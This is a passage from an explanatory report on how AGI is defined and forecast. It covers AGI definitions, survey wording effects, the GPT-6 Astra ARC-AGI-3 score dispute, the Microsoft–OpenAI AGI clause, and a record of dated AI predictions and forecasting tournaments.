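| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
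| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

"Skilled" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at level 1 in 2023 and thought that no general system had reached level 2. They deliberately did not require deployment, since laws or public distaste can keep a capable system out of use. The levels make it easier to see what two people disagree about, but they don't settle the disagreement, because Morris and colleagues did not supply the list of tasks, and whoever draws it up can move a system up or down a level.

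*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its tests, based on a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, cover ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

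The choice of equal weights matters because a system that was perfect at nine abilities but couldn't store memories would score 90%, yet remember nothing from the previous working day. Few employers would consider it 90% as useful as a human colleague. Psychologists can estimate a person's wider ability from a short test because people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Nobody has established that this is true of AI systems, which may do well on the test items and badly on the work those items are meant to represent.

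The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question resolves when most members of its expert panel agree that AGI, as the institute defines it, exists. A panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the question was written, and it can ignore a benchmark that companies have learned to game. But panelists are partly forecasting each other's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks her colleagues will take five years to recognize it should answer 2040. Panelists who have publicly predicted a late date may also be slow to agree that AGI has arrived sooner.

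### How wording moves the date

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a forecast depends on the wording of the question. In the 2023 round, the median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor. The date for full automation should have been no later than the date for HLMI, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation.

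The survey told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. That wording rules out deployment, the explanation that Sarma and colleagues favour. Some respondents may have missed the instruction, however, and taken "full automation" to include deployment, which is a natural reading.

The order of the questions is another possible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the phrase "every task". If so, the HLMI question makes people think of a very capable machine, while the occupation question makes them think of obstacles. It isn't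 clear that either date is the respondents' real opinion.

In the round published in September 2026, the medians were 2042 and 2098, so the gap had narrowed to 56 years. That is still more than three times the 16 years between 2026 and the HLMI median. Journalists can accurately quote the same survey for either an early or a late date, whichever they want.

The format of a question affects forecasts even when the definition stays the same. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019. They asked some for the probability of human-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Both questions are meant to measure the same belief, but those asked for a number of years gave timelines 57% shorter, which would turn a 40-year forecast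 into one of about 17 years. Sarma and colleagues put the usual effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years.

Changing the definition sometimes has little effect on the forecast. In a 2016 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2058. Zhang and colleagues later asked their main group when machines would beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is an easier target, and the median answer was 2060. The samples were different and the surveys were three years apart, but the easier target should have produced an earlier date. Many respondents may have been estimating when AI would match their general idea of human-level ability, whatever definition they were given.

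Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, using a type of curve that always reaches 100% in the end. This method therefore counts a researcher who thinks machines may never get there as someone who thinks they eventually will. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution about the far end of the curves.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

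ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win in as few actions as possible. People can solve all the games. The benchmark comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long conversations. Memory made more difference than reasoning effort,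 since Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and effort set to "none", far more than at maximum effort on the standard harness.

Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

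Which score counts depends on whether AGI has to be a model alone or can include the software around it. There is a reasonable case for the higher score, because a person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago, and a model that loses its earlier reasoning between moves is at a disadvantage. OpenAI also didn't build the adapter's features for this test, and any developer can use them. ARC Prize argues for the lower score on the grounds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with a minimal interface and decide for itself what to write down. The standard harness is also the only fair way to compare companies.

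The chipmaker NVIDIA built a harness that raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100%. This makes Astra's 99.9% harder to treat as proof of AGI. Anyone who accepts that score as evidence of AGI must either explain why a weaker model with better software isn't AGI too or accept that it is.

ARC Prize didn't accept either conclusion. It called Astra a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had stated when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize did acknowledge that one of its own predictions had failed. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but with the adapter Astra used fewer than the median human player on 96% of levels. That suggests that AI could pass the Atari test in Metaculus's easier question,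 although the game in that test, Montezuma's Revenge, keeps running while the player thinks.

OpenAI also changed the score it reported for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Fortune (2026) found that a draft the company sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, while the live post later gave 99.99%. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result for the adapter at maximum effort, and 99.9% is its result one setting below "xhigh", so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run. A company spokesperson called such adjustments normal.

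Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, posted "AGI has arrived". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, recounts the exchange and criticises both men. Marcus had helped write the definition with ten abilities, but he now argued from a different list of ten requirements, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. Forrester then declared that AGI had arrived, using a definition it had published in August 2025 that requires self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. Forrester itself says that Astra barely meets two of these.

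Forrester deserves some credit for writing down its criteria in advance. To reach its first stage, a system must work in a specific domain under close supervision, carry out related tasks over several days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and use memory and self-criticism to improve its actions. A system could do all of that in one field and still be far less general than most definitions of AGI require.

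OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, which puzzle games don't measure. TNW reported that in early tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor at long-running knowledge work but worse on a benchmark that weights tasks by their economic value.

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years a great deal of money depended on who could declare AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved it. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from that announcement onward.

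OpenAI's board alone could decide when AGI had arrived, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft could then have kept the models it already had but risked losing later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. It had some reason to worry, because OpenAI stood to gain from a decision that its own board controlled.

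The charter's definition is also too loose for a contract. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial threshold in 2023. Under the agreement, AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the figure comes from The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

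An accountant can at least estimate profits, but profit doesn't measure general intelligence. A system that only sold advertising, but did so extremely well, could pass this test, while a brilliant system in a crowded market might fail because competitors had driven prices down. The threshold protected Microsoft from losing its rights before it had received its return, which was presumably its purpose.

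OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement on 28 October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify it. A good deal still depended on the panel's decision:

| Right | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud | Until AGI |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI |
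| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI |

Microsoft also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Its main worry was a premature declaration of AGI, which the panel could reject. Nothing in the announced terms allowed the panel to declare AGI itself, so OpenAI still controlled when the panel would consider the question. The announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would apply. On 27 February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

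Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would continue through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and a Financial Times report, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, confirmed this.

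"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the Financial Times, adding that the company no longer feared that OpenAI would trigger the clause. In public, Microsoft spoke of "greater predictability". OpenAI wanted more customers and said that the deal "keeps the partnership, but removes the bottlenecks". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites reporting by The Information that the negotiations began over OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft thought might breach the existing contract.

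The companies replaced an event they might have fought over in court with calendar dates, without claiming to have found a better definition of AGI. A little over four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have sent the matter to the panel, with Microsoft's revenue share at stake. By September, his opinion had no effect on the contract.

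### Musk's request to a court

Elon Musk asked a San Francisco court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence, in a complaint he filed against OpenAI and Altman on 29 February 2024. He pointed to GPT-4's exam results, such as a score around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, and to a paper by Microsoft researchers that described it as an early but incomplete version of AGI. He also argued that OpenAI's new board lacked the expertise and independence to decide whether a model was AGI.

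This was a weak case on the facts. Passing the bar exam falls far short of doing most of a lawyer's job, and "incomplete" was a large concession in the paper he relied on. But the complaint identified a real problem with the contract, because a board that depended on Microsoft's money might put off declaring AGI indefinitely.

The court never ruled on it. Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court that August, and the case went to trial on 27 April 2026, the day the companies announced the end of the clause. By then the dispute was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a for-profit business. The Irish Times reported that Musk accused OpenAI of deceiving him into making a charitable contribution and Microsoft of helping.

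### Whether there is one threshold at all

Critics object that AI's abilities are too uneven for AGI to arrive at a particular moment, as all these attempts assume. GPT-5 could earn more than half the marks on the ten-ability test with none for storing long-term memories, and Astra can beat most people at an unfamiliar puzzle but forget what it learned when the session ends. People's abilities vary too, but within limits that make "human level" a useful description. The phrase might never fit a machine that is far above people at some tasks and far below them at others, in which case the date of AGI would depend mostly on which abilities someone decided to count.

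One reply is that "all tasks" remains a coherent target however uneven the abilities are. Let *r*ᵢ(*t*) be the best system's performance on task *i* at time *t*, divided by human performance. AI has reached human level at everything when

minᵢ *r*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ 1

that is, when the ratio for its worst task reaches 1. How far ahead it is at other tasks doesn't matter. "Most tasks" is just as well defined once someone fixes the share, and unevenness only pulls the two dates apart. Suppose AI passes people at 95 of 100 tasks by 2028 and at the last five by 2045. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2028 and someone who says 2045 can agree about every fact.

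The reply is logically sound, but someone still has to list the tasks and decide whether to compare AI with a typical person, a professional or the best in the world. They also have to exclude jobs for which being human is itself a qualification, such as serving on a jury. The AI Impacts survey specifies most of this for HLMI, but its respondents still gave dates 56 years apart for two versions of nearly the same target.

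A coherent target can also be the wrong one to plan around. In the example, a government that waited for the last five tasks would be 17 years late for most of the effects on jobs. It would do better to ask when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work, such as bookkeeping or drug design, at a price employers would pay.

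## How have dated public predictions turned out?

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, made four ten-year forecasts in a talk. A computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics valued, while most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The philosopher Dreyfus (1965) quoted all four in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and hoped that the field would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality. None had clearly come true by then. The chess forecast came true forty years after the talk, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

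Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment. This reading seems too generous. Comparative advantage determines who does a job most economically, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. Simon's claim about what machines could do still covered all human work, and it had not come true by 1980, when the twenty years ended.

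Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That was wrong by any reasonable definition of a generation. The prediction most often quoted against him, that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in "three to eight years", may not be his. Life magazine attributed it to him in 1970, but Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser doubts the article's accuracy because it contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

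The mathematician I. J. Good is a better case for study because he gave several dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year of an "explosive development in science" led by machines, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved from about 1979 to about 1994. No ultraintelligent machine had appeared by 2004, the end of his last range.

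These men weren't typical of their field. In a 1972 survey that Muehlhauser cites, only 27% of computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence expected adult human-level AI within 20 years.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

The best-known attempt to study such forecasts in bulk is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI.

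Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year given a 50% chance if the forecaster named one. If a forecaster dated only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged. These rules can assign different years to forecasters who agree. For example, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could end up 50 years apart.

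Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular theories. The first, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, failed. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second, that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, had more support. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

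That conclusion rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. What they had apparently read as one recorded how each forecaster had reached the date, and "expert authority" was one of the possible entries. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good therefore appeared as experts on some occasions and as non-experts on others. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again by what they did for a living:

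| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". Predictions cluster around 20 years ahead mainly among AGI researchers and futurists, the people most invested in the subject. AI Impacts removed duplicates and doubtful entries from the collection and found a similar split among the remaining 65 predictions. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make a career of it, so the gap may reflect who enters the field as much as what they learn there.

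The cluster may not represent forecasters in general, because Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned-up forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The comparison with failed predictions has a separate flaw, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented case much like this one. If equal numbers of people in 1980, 1990 and 2000 had predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, then by the end of 2010 all three batches of ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two batches of twenty-year predictions and one of thirty-year predictions. Half of the failed predictions would have had ten-year deadlines, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than predictions as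 a whole. If the timelines look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then older predictions probably differed from newer ones, and the failure of the old ones is weaker evidence about the new ones.

The earliest forecasts stand out. All six from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, where 30 years is the median for the whole collection. If they had come from the same mix of opinion as the rest, the chance of all six falling below the median would be about 1 in 64.

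### Hinton, Musk and Altman

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto conference in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The five-year prediction was wrong. By 2021 AI could match specialists at spotting particular conditions on particular kinds of scan, but it could not do a radiologist's whole job. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Even ten years, which would end in late 2026, looks too short for AI to take over the whole job. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% between 2016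 and 2025.

Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, grades this "mostly false" but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. The grade seems right. AI beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming by the end of 2025, but being "smarter than any single human" surely requires more than winning at selected subjects. In 2025, before that deadline had passed, Musk made a stronger claim with more confidence, saying that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

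Sam Altman made a more careful prediction in a January 2025 essay, writing that "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". Programmers did start handing whole tasks to agents in 2025, so the first part was partly true, at least for software. At the end of the year, there was little evidence for the second part. But because Altman wrote "may", the prediction can't be proved wrong, and counting it as a miss ignores his wording.

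### Amodei and 90% of the code

In an interview on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). Programmers would still decide what to build and how to design it. The deadline for the 90 percent prediction was 10 September 2025.

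He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, which is the natural reading, he was wrong by a wide margin. Google, which has some of the best tools, said in April 2025 that AI wrote well over 30% of its code.

After the deadline passed, Amodei interpreted his prediction more narrowly. In October 2025 he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, he again said it had come true in some places, but he called the share of lines of code written by AI a weak measure, very different from replacing 90% of engineers. He also said that AI in general had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast, but it is several times longer than the period he had allowed for his prediction about code.

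*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code is code that has passed review and joined the main version of a program. Anthropic would be unlikely to write "over 80%" if the figure had reached 90%, so the company as a whole had probably still not reached 90% eight months after the deadline. Amodei's October statement could still be true of many teams. If Claude wrote 92% of the code on seven out of ten teams and 40% on the other three, the company's average would be 76% even though most teams had passed 90%.

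The verdict also depends on what counts as code and what counts as writing it. Suppose that in one week Claude writes 4,850 lines for a team, which merges 850 of them and discards the rest. The engineers write and merge another 150 by hand. AI has written 97% of all the lines but only 85% of the merged ones. If the lines belong to 20 separate changes, and an engineer had to fix 12 of them, AI did 40% of the changes alone. Google has used another measure, which divides the characters its programmers accept from AI suggestions by all the characters they accept or type. This measure excludes pasted code.

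| 90% of what? | Evidence | Verdict for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | Google at well over 30% that spring | False |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% in May 2026 | Probably false |
| Code on some Anthropic teams | Amodei's statements | Probably true, but outsiders can't check |
| Programmers' work | Engineers still specify, review and repair | False, but Amodei didn't claim it |

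*2025 in AI predictions* marks Amodei's March 2025 claim about how much code AI would write "false in the relevant sense" and adds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. The verdict is right, because the claim was false on its plainest reading. The reason is a little unfair, since a share of "the code" most naturally means a share of lines. The claim was closer to the truth at Anthropic, Amodei's own company. Anyone who dismissed it at the time as pure salesmanship, and expected Claude to be writing perhaps a fifth of Anthropic's code a year later, was further off about Anthropic than Amodei was.

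### When the sceptics were wrong

Dreyfus is the sceptic people most like to mock, partly for a claim that isn't in his report. According to *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com, he asserted that no program could beat even a ten-year-old at chess. He actually reported that a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960, and added, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." Two years after the report, he lost to Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack. He called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017). His loss made his description of chess programs in 1965 out of date, but it didn't refute a prediction.

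He made a bolder claim that was wrong. He argued that a human player adjusts what she means by "danger" to suit the position, while a program has to define it in advance. A program with a crude definition would play crudely, and one that tried to take everything into account would loop forever and never move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and at that speed fairly crude definitions were good enough to beat the world champion.

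Dreyfus also said that understanding ordinary language was wholly beyond digital computers. Muehlhauser had expected the report to be poor but was impressed by it. He thought Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by the methods of the 1960s, and that Dreyfus was largely right about those methods. Even so, Dreyfus was wrong to predict that progress would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", since today's language models run on digital chips.

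Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. That same year, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". It took 19 years, until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Simon's chess forecast was too short by a factor of four, and Hut's Go forecast was too long by a factor of at least five.

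In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. He believed that no text explained this and that a model trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, language models trained only on text were correctly answering that the object would move. LeCun can still maintain that they don't understand the answer, but he had also said that the information was not in the text.

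Some doubters have since said they were wrong. In 2023 Jessica Taylor doubted that by 2025 AI would be able to do both an awkward word-repetition exercise and similar tasks that people find easy. She now judges that prediction false and says she underestimated the models. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, admits that he once thought people who staked their careers on AI were making "a pretty bad bet". He names some who became very successful, but a writer would be more likely to remember them than those who didn't.

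Sceptics' dated predictions can also prove correct. Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that, by the end of that year, no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and none did. He had specified the tasks, the number and the date, so nobody had to interpret the prediction to check it.

### Why lists of failures mislead

*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* is a typical web list, with Simon and Minsky near the top. Its compiler chose forecasts because they had failed, so readers can't use it to estimate how often forecasts fail. One could compile an equally embarrassing list of overly pessimistic forecasts from Dreyfus, Hofstadter, Hut and LeCun, but it would have the same defect.

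*2025 in AI predictions* is a better record because it includes claims that came true. Of the twelve claims it grades, one was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The review warns that people who make notable near-term predictions tend to be those who expect AI to be impressive. Its selection also favors specific claims because they can be graded sooner.

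AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that early predictions are more likely to be published, because people tend to announce beliefs they think others don't share, and because AI in ten years is more alarming than AI in a hundred. Record-keeping can add to this bias. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the MIRI collection originally recorded Kurzweil's side as a prediction but not Kapor's, which was that none would. AI Impacts estimates, very roughly, that such biases make the dates in public statements less than a decade earlier than those in surveys.

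Predictions with short deadlines also get onto the lists of past predictions first, because they can be checked sooner. In 1960 the computer scientist Herbert Gelernter wrote that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Dreyfus could call that prediction a failure in 1965, when Simon's ten-year forecasts still had two years to run.

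Vague predictions may never be shown to be right or wrong. In the same 1957 talk, Simon said that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future". This was a far larger claim than his chess prediction, but nobody can say when it failed. Amodei appears on lists of bad predictions because he gave a percentage and a date, while an executive who said only that AI would soon transform programming, in that same month, appears on none of them.

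### Dates still open

Several well-known predictions have yet to come due, including some from people who expect little.

| Who | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Early 2027 |
| Taylor G. Lunt, 2025 | AI will not substantially speed up software projects | End of 2027 |
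| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI "probably" during this president's term | January 2029 |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher, 2025 | AGI feels about a decade away | About 2035 |

Musk's prediction is the easiest to prove wrong, because he said "for sure." Legg has kept the same date since well before the current AI boom, and he deserves credit for that. In 2025 he said this date now meant a 50% chance of AGI within three years.

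In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala reasonably thought that Kurzweil's claim could be checked as it stood. Language models have since passed some five-minute Turing tests, but the rules of Kurzweil's bet with Kapor require hours of interviews by a panel of judges. Kurzweil could therefore be right under one version of the test and still lose the bet.

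## How accurate have scored forecasts of AI progress been?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid some of the problems with lists of famous predictions. The organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, and they keep every forecast, right or wrong. Many questions are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, because a benchmark gives a definite score by a set date.

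### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a prize contest in which forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, their median forecast on MATH, a set of school competition problems, was about 13%. The best system scored 50%, close to the 52% they had expected for 2025, and by the end of 2024 the best models scored above 90%. The June 2022 forecasts were also too low on the MMLU exam questions (57% forecast, 67.5% actual) and slightly too low on recognising actions in videos (73% against 75%). The only overestimate was on classifying images altered to fool the system (70% against 67%). Two of the four results fell outside the ranges that the forecasters had been 90% sure of. Steinhardt said his own expectations had been even lower than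 theirs.

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, 352 machine-learning researchers predicted when AI would reach a list of milestones. They expected it to write a good high-school essay by 2026, which language models could do by 2023. They expected it to match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in about 2050. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but none did. The survey named no judge, so anyone scoring the forecasts has to decide afterwards what counts as reaching a milestone, but the error of about 25 years on the Putnam is hard to dispute.

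The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had stricter questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 domain experts and superforecasters for it, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
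|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system doing so at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively, where 1 is the worst possible score.

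Participants made all these forecasts before ChatGPT came out, and all four outcomes depended on how fast language models would improve. Someone who misjudged that pace would have been wrong on every question, so the four errors in the table are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

The same participants were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less than it did. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate technical progress.

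Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. But predicting no change on the AI benchmarks would have been very inaccurate. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, although the medians still didn't beat trend extrapolation.

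### Forecasts since 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. They expected unusually fast progress, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the median forecasts with the outcomes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

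| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
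| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the ones from 2022. The forecasters had a shorter period to predict and already knew that language models were improving quickly.

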